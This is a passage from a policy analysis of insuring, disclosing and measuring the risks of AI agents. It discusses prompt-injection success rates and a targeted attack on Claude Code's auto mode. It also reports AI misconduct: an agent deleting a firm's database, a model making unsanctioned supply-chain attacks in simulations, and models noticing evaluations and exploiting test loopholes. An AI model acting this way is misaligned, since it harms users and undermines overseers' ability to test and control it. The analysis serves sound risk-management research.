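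The main lesson from cyber insurance is to agree on basic safeguards early. In 2020 and 2021, criminals carried out a wave of ransomware attacks, locking companies' files and demanding payment. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have made the wave less severe by requiring multi-factor authentication sooner. For AI agents, Meta's Rule of Two could serve as a similar minimum requirement.

### A narrow mandate or a broad one

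Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as they require drivers to. Trout argues that the obvious approach, a law making thousands of developers and businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, would achieve little. Insurers would compete for the new customers, charge too little and learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest AI companies would buy cover from captives, insurers that they own, so no outsider would check their work.

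Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models and only to named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and an insurer owned by the developer wouldn't count. With so much money at risk on so few customers, the insurer would have to study how a catastrophe might happen instead of waiting for claims.

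No insurer sells such a policy today. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which a leading developer could easily pay. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten that if they didn't, it would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly at a higher price.

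This is a good plan for a model that might help someone shut down a power grid, but it would do nothing for PocketOS or for a user whose browser agent sends a tax file to a stranger. Their losses are far too small for it to cover, and the people who run the agents have more control over those losses than the model's developer does. For everyday accidents, either the voluntary insurance market will have to improve or governments will have to accept the weaker effects of a broader mandate.

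### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues deal mainly with these everyday accidents. They want insurers to pool their incident records, agree on standards and keep testing customers' agents after selling a policy. They think large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

Trout and colleagues propose several layers of cover for catastrophes. One model is American nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government acts as a backstop. For AI, a mutual insurer owned by developers could work alongside ordinary insurers, with the government taking the losses that neither could bear. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that.

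Catastrophe bonds could add another layer of cover. Investors hand over money in advance and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money and uses it to pay claims. The bonds bring in investors from outside the insurance industry, but they are expensive because the full amount has to be set aside from the start. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

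AI also lacks a good trigger for catastrophe bonds. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed. An AI bond might pay out when a major provider has an outage, but Leung and colleagues point out that an outage might cause few insured losses, while a model that kept running and gave bad answers could cause many. They expect catastrophe bonds and government support to arrive later than simpler measures, such as companies using more than one model provider.

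The people who make these proposals have an interest in them. Trout and three co-authors of the 2026 report work for AIUC, and other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, all of which would gain from a larger market. AIUC also produced the report's estimate that good AI insurance could be worth some $200 billion to the American economy over ten years. That figure deserves little weight because AIUC reached it by changing one score in an International Monetary Fund model by an amount it had assumed. The case for the narrow mandate is less obviously self-serving, since a mutual owned by AI developers would ideally provide the cover and AIUC didn't fund the research.

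### Carelessness, capture and harms without a claim

Insurers have long experience with moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of every loss, require safeguards and check that these stay in place, and refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms. Even with insurance, PocketOS would still have had a strong reason to keep a separate backup if it had to pay the first £50,000 of any data loss.

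Criminals are harder to manage, because insurance can make a victim more attractive to them. A thief who hijacks an agent and steals a company's files may demand a larger ransom if the company has insurance to pay it. Insurers have limited this problem in kidnap insurance, where there are few enough of them to take a common approach. Cyber insurers have been less successful, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurance can't replace the police.

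Another worry is that AI companies would control their own mutual and use it to protect themselves. Trout points out that courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping normal practice poor. Strict liability would remove most of that incentive, and the requirement for a strong financial rating would make it harder for members to push their premiums too low. These protections are reasonable, but they depend on a change in liability law that no American legislature has made for advanced AI.

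Insurers might also lobby against stricter laws, or give governments an excuse not to regulate. The record is mixed. Trout cites a study that found the insurance lobby had surprisingly little influence on American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s, and car insurers campaigned to make airbags compulsory. But insurers have an incentive to prevent only the harms they would have to pay for.

Insurance can do little about persuasion because a misled voter usually has no legal claim. By contrast, a family whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot can sue, and the developer's insurer may have to pay millions. Trout accepts that insurance will always struggle with harm spread thinly over many people, because insurance depends on what courts will compensate. An insurer would therefore rightly press a chatbot's developer to protect vulnerable children, but it would have no financial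 reason to care how many votes the chatbot changed.

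## Disclosure duties, warnings and approval prompts

A disclosure duty requires an AI company to tell people about a hazard it can't remove, so that they can decide what to do about it. Allergen labels work the same way. Food companies can't take the allergen out of a peanut, so many countries make them name peanuts on the packet, which lets someone with an allergy choose something else.

People can't consent to a risk they have never heard of. Buyers who can't tell a well-protected browser agent from a poorly protected one will probably pick whichever is cheaper or does more, so the developer that paid for safeguards gains nothing from them. Regulators also need to know which accidents happen, and how often, to write sensible rules.

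The peanut label works in unusually good conditions, though, because its readers know they have an allergy and can choose another snack. A warning that a browser agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page is much harder to act on, because people have to work out which of their tasks are dangerous and whether any rival product is safer.

### What four audiences need to know

The facts worth disclosing depend on the decision the reader has to make.

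| Audience | Decision | What they need to know about a hazard that will remain |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to give the agent this task and access to these accounts | That a stranger's text can redirect the agent, which tasks make this more likely, and how to limit the damage |
| Business buyer | Which product to buy and what access to grant it | Attack success rates with the safeguards the buyer will actually get, which permissions the agent needs, what it logs, and who pays for losses |
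| Regulator | Whether to demand changes or restrict the product | Full test methods and results, including failures, and reports of serious incidents |
| Public | Whether to tolerate the risk from other people's use | What has gone wrong, who was hurt, and why the developer judged the risk acceptable |

One document can't do all of this. Hardly anyone will read a long safety report before asking an agent to book a hotel, and a warning short enough for those users to read would be useless to a company's security team. Some facts also shouldn't go to everyone. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish much of their documentation in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but accept that a developer may leave out details of security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them.

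### Europe's rules on revealing that a machine is involved

The broadest disclosure duties now in force are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared less than two weeks earlier. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* divides the article into four obligations:

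- Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and agents must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people concerned.
- Organisations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health. The text needs no label if someone with relevant expertise and the power to reject it has properly reviewed it.

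This summer's amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but made few changes to Article 50. Providers of systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that extension has now expired. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't predict when it will deal with a person, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines treat it as obvious that a coding assistant is AI, so it needs no such notice. They also largely exempt source code from the requirement to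 mark AI-generated content.

Under Article 50, people therefore learn that a machine is involved, but little about what could go wrong. The notice helps a landlord who gets an email from a tenant's agent, but not the tenant, who installed the agent and already knows what it is. If the agent only reads someone's confidential email, that person probably won't get a notice, because the agent never interacts with them. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI, but Article 50 doesn't require it to disclose that someone has instructed it to change the user's mind.

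### American laws and the threat of pre-emption

In the United States, the main disclosure laws for advanced AI are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. They must also report incidents involving catastrophic risks, as the law defines them.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act will require developers of frontier models to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier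 AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments bring the law closer to California's and let New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules and enforce them.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowers the fines and omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. Without them, the regulator will depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

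The federal government may override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft preemption bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

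The duties to publish might survive in federal law even if the state laws don't. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier model rules in the draft Great American AI Act closely follow those in California and New York, and in a similar Illinois bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. But *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, September 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

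In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Some providers of high-risk systems will also have to report directly to that office once the postponed rules for those systems apply, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

These reporting duties mainly cover severe harm or particular kinds of system, so they miss most of the accidents that browser and coding agents cause. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report about PocketOS's deleted database, and it doesn't require one when a hijacked agent sends one person's tax file to a stranger. This is unfortunate because insurers and buyers could learn more from many small accidents than from a catastrophe that has never happened.

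### When no repair is coming

Security researchers have a well-tested routine for ordinary software flaws. They tell the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and then someone publishes the details. Waiting a few weeks to publish makes sense because earlier publication would help attackers, while users could do little until the patch arrived. Many researchers also set a publication deadline, which pressures the maker to hurry.

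The routine breaks down when the hazard is inherent. A researcher who waited for a complete fix for prompt injection might never publish, and a deadline achieves less when the maker has no such fix to ship. The maker may also not agree that there is anything to report, as when OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's findings on the design of its Atlas browser.

It makes more sense for developers to tell users about the general hazard but withhold a particular attack until they have trained the model to resist it. Attackers already know that hidden text can steer an agent, but they may not know which particular text fools the current model. OpenAI did roughly this in December 2025, when it spoke openly about the wider hazard but published the resignation-letter attack only after using it to strengthen the agent.

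Code execution allows a similar split. A developer can keep a sandbox vulnerability secret until it is fixed, while openly warning that an agent with permission to delete live data may delete the wrong data. Persuasion is harder to handle this way because research on what makes a chatbot convincing can help a political campaign as much as it helps voters, and no later patch can undo that. But campaigns can run their own experiments, so secrecy would mostly keep the findings from voters.

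### What companies disclose

Leading developers publish a fair amount about these hazards, including attack success rates and counts of an agent's mistakes. But each developer picks its own tests. Anthropic reported how often its chosen attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, while OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an older OpenAI model, so buyers could not use these results to choose between the two.

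Companies that use AI tell their investors much less. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to sort AI-related passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. However, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained substantive disclosure, which Jaworski and Sutton define as describing a specific mechanism and giving concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that AI is changing fast and may affect the business doesn't count, because any company could make it.

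Across all those years, only seven reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had already caused. In a trial on 474 passages, the language model flagged 40 as describing harm, and all 40 were false alarms, so the researchers reviewed every flagged passage in the full set by hand. Perhaps these companies had few accidents serious enough to mention, but an investor can't tell from the reports whether they left any out.

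### Labels and warnings about persuasion

Disclosure to users is meant to change what they do or believe. Researchers have tested this most directly for persuasion, where the effect seems to depend on the information in the notice.

Labelling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In July 2024, for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100.

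Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not measurably change how much the message persuaded them. Persuasion was an estimated 0.11 points higher with the label than without it. A large reduction is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval allows for at most about 1.7 points, which would leave most of the persuasion intact. The study used policies on which few people had firm views and tested only one message for each, so a label might matter more for other policies or messages.

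A British experiment supports the same conclusion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on an article about a major policy proposal with a representative sample of adults. The AI label made the article seem less accurate and made readers less interested in the policy, but had no significant effect on how many supported the policy.

In a conversation, labelling an AI may even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something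 whose opinion they can't change. They might argue back more about a subject like taxes than about exercise. Still, the finding is awkward for Article 50, which requires that people be told they are talking to an AI.

There is still a reason to keep the notice. People may want to know that they are talking to a machine before they confide in it, whatever effect the notice has on their opinions. But a legislator who wants to protect voters should look for a different message.

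Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, seem to have found a warning that helps. They told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants then talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling some of them which side the model would take made no significant difference.

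The percentage sounds larger than the underlying change, which was about two points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the results that way. The participants had also read the warning just before the conversation. A notice that people saw months ago, when they signed up, would probably do less, and people might soon stop noticing one that appears every day. However, the warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which suggests that it needn't discourage them from using helpful answers. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it would also weaken beneficial persuasion, such as a chatbot's advice to a smoker to quit.

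### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If warnings about motives help, hidden motives might be especially dangerous. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this outside the usual survey setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden instruction to persuade. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

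Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. This also applies to the large effects in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

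The experiment can't show whether disclosure made the chatbot 20 times more persuasive, because the groups also differed in how much argument they heard. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them its purpose, which is much closer to what Orchinik and Rand did.

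The study bears on disclosure in a more limited way. It shows that people can change their minds a lot in a conversation that is plainly an attempt to persuade them, so openness alone is weak protection. It also makes a duty to reveal hidden political instructions look less urgent than many people thought, at least for one policy over eight weeks. There is still a good case for the duty, because although a one-point shift is small for a single user, a developer that slanted a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could repeat it across a whole electorate, and nobody would know to object.

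### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is a warning about a specific action. OpenAI designed its agents to ask before some consequential steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and tells users to check that the action is right and that the information is appropriate to share. These prompts have an important advantage over a general warning because they arrive when the user can still stop the harm. OpenAI estimated that they removed about 90% of the risk from Operator's mistakes, but a benefit that large depends on users reading them.

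Whether people read approval prompts probably depends on how often they have to. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 would do serious damage. A programmer would see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. Reading each request for ten seconds would take about 17 minutes a day, or nearly 14 hours for each dangerous request. That could be worthwhile if the request would delete a company's only copy of its customer records. If the agent works on a copy that someone can restore in five minutes, reading carefully would waste the programmer's time, and many will sensibly stop.

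A high approval rate wouldn't prove that users are careless, since even an attentive programmer in this example would approve 4,999 of 5,000 requests. A fairer test would mix a few harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and measure what share of them users caught. That share would also help in judging Claude Code's auto mode, whose automated checks let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Auto mode would be less safe than manual approval if programmers would have stopped nearly all of those commands, but safer if they would have approved half of them.

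Prompts also catch some harms much better than others. If a hijacked agent asks whether to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, almost anyone would notice. But an attacker who wants an invoice sent to a false address can use one that differs from the accountant's real address by a single letter. With code, a prompt may show the user a command without making its consequences clear. A user asked to approve installing a package, for instance, can't tell from the prompt what a stranger has put inside it.

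Developers can make approval prompts more useful by reserving them for actions that are rare and hard to undo, and by describing what each action would do. "Delete 40,000 customer records and their backups" is easier to judge than a line of code. Ordinary software, not the agent, needs to write that description, because a hijacked agent could mislead the user about its action.

### Do warnings shift the blame?

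Warnings and approval prompts appeal to developers partly because they can shift blame to users. OpenAI's safety advice to Atlas users is sound, but when an agent sends a confidential file to a thief, it also lets the company point out that the user left the agent logged in and clicked "approve". It seems unfair to blame users for not watching closely enough, since people use an agent so that they don't have to.

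The complaint is justified when users can do little with the warning. A voter who learns that chatbots may be biased has no practical way to check every claim in a long conversation, while the developer could test the claims before release. The complaint is weaker when a company ignores clear advice to keep an agent away from its live database. Under the EU's new liability rules, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is sensible.

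Defenders of disclosure can also reply that it can work even if users don't read it. Most people have never read a system card, but a security team, an insurer or a reporter might. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found more incidents, reporters questioned outside experts, and the EU's AI Office asked both companies for information.

Those incidents also show that a legal duty to disclose adds most when the evidence is in a company's internal test logs, which outside researchers cannot see. Researchers can discover and publish browser agents' vulnerability to prompt injection themselves, so a developer gains little by hiding it. Anthropic's incidents became public because the company looked for them and disclosed what it found. A company that expected lawsuits might have preferred not to look.

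## Can the remaining risk be measured well enough to accept or insure?

Accepting or insuring a risk requires an estimate of how much harm remains. Testers can now measure fairly well how often a particular set of attacks succeeds against a particular product. But to estimate how many people an agent will harm next year, and at what cost, a developer or insurer also needs several other figures that hardly anyone has.

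### Attack success rates in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, has some of the most detailed figures. Anthropic ran the browsing test itself, and the security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the other tests. The main safeguard was a scanner that inspects what the agent reads before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic also switched on a filter that can block the agent's actions.

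| What the agent was doing | Attackers and attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, using tools and operating a computer | 1,804 stored attacks that had worked on several models | 0.1% of single attempts, 1.0% within 15 attempts | No figure |
| Coding | A program trained on the same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | A stronger version of that program, same scenarios and attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
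| Operating a computer | A program trained on the same 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Professional red-teamers' attacks, developed against an older model, 10 attempts in each of 110 test environments | 2.64% | 0% |

The coding figures are high partly because the test was deliberately harsh. The attacking program had practised on the scenarios it would face, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up, and every failed attempt risks detection.

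The product's design also raised them, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a filter suspects that a request involves hacking. In the test with the stronger program, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including all those that led to successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but customers get both models, so their risk includes the older one.

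PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test by an AI security company, compares recent models from several developers. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five tries at each case. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3%, which supports OpenAI's statement that Astra is much more robust. But the margins of error are too wide for an insurer to predict how many claims to expect. Gemini 4 Carbon's true rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 0.2% to 4.6%, a roughly twentyfold range.

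OpenAI's own October figure for another model, GPT-6 Sol, was 97.13% robustness to instructions hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded.

An attack's success rate depends on the test and the safeguards, so no single percentage gives the risk of using an agent. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0% of the time in browsing with all safeguards on, 10.0% of the time in PromptArmor's test, and 90.93% of the time when the stronger coding program attacked it without scanners. Results can also change when a benchmark is updated. The Decoder reported that attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% in Anthropic's September results, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks to the set it reported and changed which filters were on.

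A score of zero also leaves the true rate uncertain. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fable 5.1's browsing test had 1,100 attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 0.27%. But the ten attempts in each environment have a lot in common, so it is safer to count only the 110 environments, which raises the limit to about 2.7%.

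Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. After 720 injections had failed against auto mode in Claude Code, the researcher Johann Rehberger tried a new, targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

### From one hostile page to a thousand

Suppose an attack on a hostile page succeeds only 0.1% of the time. An agent that reads many such pages is still in danger. If p is the chance of success per page and the agent meets n hostile pages, with each outcome independent of the others, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

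1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile page | After 10 pages | After 100 pages | After 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a developer makes its agent ten times harder to fool, users who respond by letting it read ten times as many hostile pages are about as exposed as before.

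The formula works less well for repeated attacks on the same task, because the attempts aren't independent. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, an attacker would have had about a 79% chance of success after eight, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%.

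The coding test of Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. With scanners on, attacks succeeded 2.05% of the time. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had independently had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. Attacks seem to fail almost always on some tasks and succeed often on others. An average rate is therefore useful to an insurer only if its customers give their agents a mix of tasks similar to the test's.

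### One attack, a million users

An insurer also needs to know whether its customers will have losses at the same time. Suppose a million people use one agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of being the victim of a hijacking this year. The expected number of victims is 1,000.

Suppose each of a million people has a 0.1% chance of being a victim, so the expected number of victims is 1,000. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, and the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If the whole risk instead comes from a single attack that works on everyone or on no one, the expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance of no victims and a 0.1% chance of a million.

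If each victim loses £100, the expected loss is £100,000 in both cases. If the losses are independent, an insurer could set aside £110,000 and almost never run short. To be sure of covering the single attack, it would need £100 million.

Even a weak connection between customers makes a large difference. If N is the number of users and ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the standard deviation is:

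√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

If customers' losses have a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of victims rises from 32 to about 3,160. With that correlation, signing up more customers does little to make the insurer's losses more predictable.

When one model serves all users, losses from hijacking are closer to those from a single attack than to independent losses. Every copy of the model has the same trained parameters, so text that hijacks one copy will often hijack the others. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Using several models helps only partly, because some attacks work on more than one. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 stored attacks because they worked across models, and some of the browsing attacks that red-teamers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still worked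 on newer Claude models.

A million victims would still be unlikely. The hostile text has to reach each user, and many users won't have given their agents access to anything worth stealing. The text doesn't work every time, and the developer can block it once someone notices. A sensible estimate would allow for a small chance of tens or hundreds of thousands of victims, whereas the independent calculation puts that chance near zero.

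Independence is a better assumption for coding agents' accidents, which usually happen to one customer at a time.

### What a success rate leaves out

The same attack success rate can mean very different risks, depending on how often an agent encounters attacks. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day, or 36,500 a year, and falls for 0.1% of attacks. The chance of at least one hijacking during the year is about 0.4% if one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and about 31% if one page in 100 does.

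The size of the loss is also uncertain. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. That average may help a large company, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user loses when an agent sends out a tax file. If the agent in the example falls for between 0.1% and 1% of attacks, and each successful attack costs between £100 and £10,000, the expected loss could be anything from about 37p to £36,500 a year, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a sensible premium.

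Unlike hail, attackers also choose their targets and react to what they find. A thief looks for the weakest agent with access to the most money. Others copy attacks that work, and attackers stopped by a defence may move to another product. Last year's attack frequency and success rate can therefore become outdated as soon as agents get access to more bank accounts.

Injection tests also miss harm that an agent causes without an attacker's instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated hacking tests and watched for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour, so the result is evidence of a tendency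 but does not measure how often customers will see it.

Incident records could fill some of these gaps, but they are incomplete. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI-generated content for crimes such as fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Records of agents' accidents are similarly limited because they include only what someone reported. To calculate an accident rate from cases such as PocketOS's deleted database, an insurer would also need to know how many jobs agents finished safely, which is mostly recorded in private logs.

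### The cost of a changed opinion

For persuasion, it is hard even to define a successful attack. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse harmful requests. The model had to run a weeks-long influence campaign on simulated social media, in one scenario to reduce turnout for a candidate and in another to inflame social divisions. Its median scores over eight runs at the highest difficulty were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32.

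Those scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can run deceptive campaigns with little human oversight. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between very capable models and because other copies of Claude had played the people being manipulated. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which is reassuring about ordinary misuse but doesn't show how well such a campaign would work on real voters.

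Experiments with real people give better estimates of the effect, but not of the loss it causes. If a slanted chatbot moves a million voters by one percentage point, about as much as the covert chatbot did in the eight-week experiment, 10,000 answers change. A campaign's spending per vote shows what a vote is worth to the campaign, but not what the voter has lost. People also disagree about whether there is a loss. Everyone involved regards a deleted database as damage, whereas supporters of a policy may welcome a shift towards it.

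### Who checks the developer's judgement

A developer has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk despite this uncertainty, and outsiders have no established way to check whether it chose well. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the world's risk management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

More testing won't necessarily solve this. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) gives an example. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2's general behaviour and looked for signs inside the model that it thought it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts, those signs were connected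 to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The same doubt could apply to any success rate from a laboratory, although this audit didn't test prompt injection.

Developers' criteria can also be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this mostly leads to good decisions but wants to know what score would have triggered the stricter biological threshold. The request is reasonable because outsiders can't check a criterion that has no number.

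Words such as "low" have the same problem. After the break-ins during hacking tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The change shows that Anthropic took the incidents seriously, but neither term is a probability that an insurer could use or a regulator could later check against what happened.

### Pricing a risk before the data arrive

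Optimists can reply that insurers often start with poor data. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018 against drift, a decline in performance as the world becomes less like a model's training data. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, yet they estimated the risk more accurately than the government did. An insurer can charge extra for uncertainty, cap its payments and change its prices every year as claims arrive. Regulators can likewise approve a product for limited use and expand the approval later.

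This reply is convincing for accidents by coding agents, because the losses are mostly separate and insurers would soon learn from claims how often they happen. It is weaker for a mass hijacking. Drift is easier to insure than hijacking because nobody is trying to cause it, and a customer can measure a model's accuracy as it changes. A cap on each policy also doesn't limit the insurer's total loss. If one attack hit 10,000 customers with £1 million of cover each, the insurer could owe £10 billion.

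Insurers would also learn slowly from experience. If a mass hijacking has a 0.1% chance each year, there is a 99% chance of ten years without one. If the annual chance is 0.01%, that rises to 99.9%. A decade without claims would therefore hardly help an insurer tell the two risks apart.

Better data could narrow the dispute sooner than waiting for claims would. Developers could publish how many suspected injections their scanners find per million pages and how many attacks get through. Anthropic already runs scanners in many of its products, so it should have much of this information. Companies could give insurers records of accidents and near misses, along with the total number of jobs their agents did. If agents completed three million similar jobs without a serious deletion, an insurer could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious deletions was below one per million jobs.

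To estimate correlation, testers could try the same new attacks on all the leading products in the same week and publish which products failed together. They could repeat the test a few days later to see how quickly each developer had blocked the attacks.

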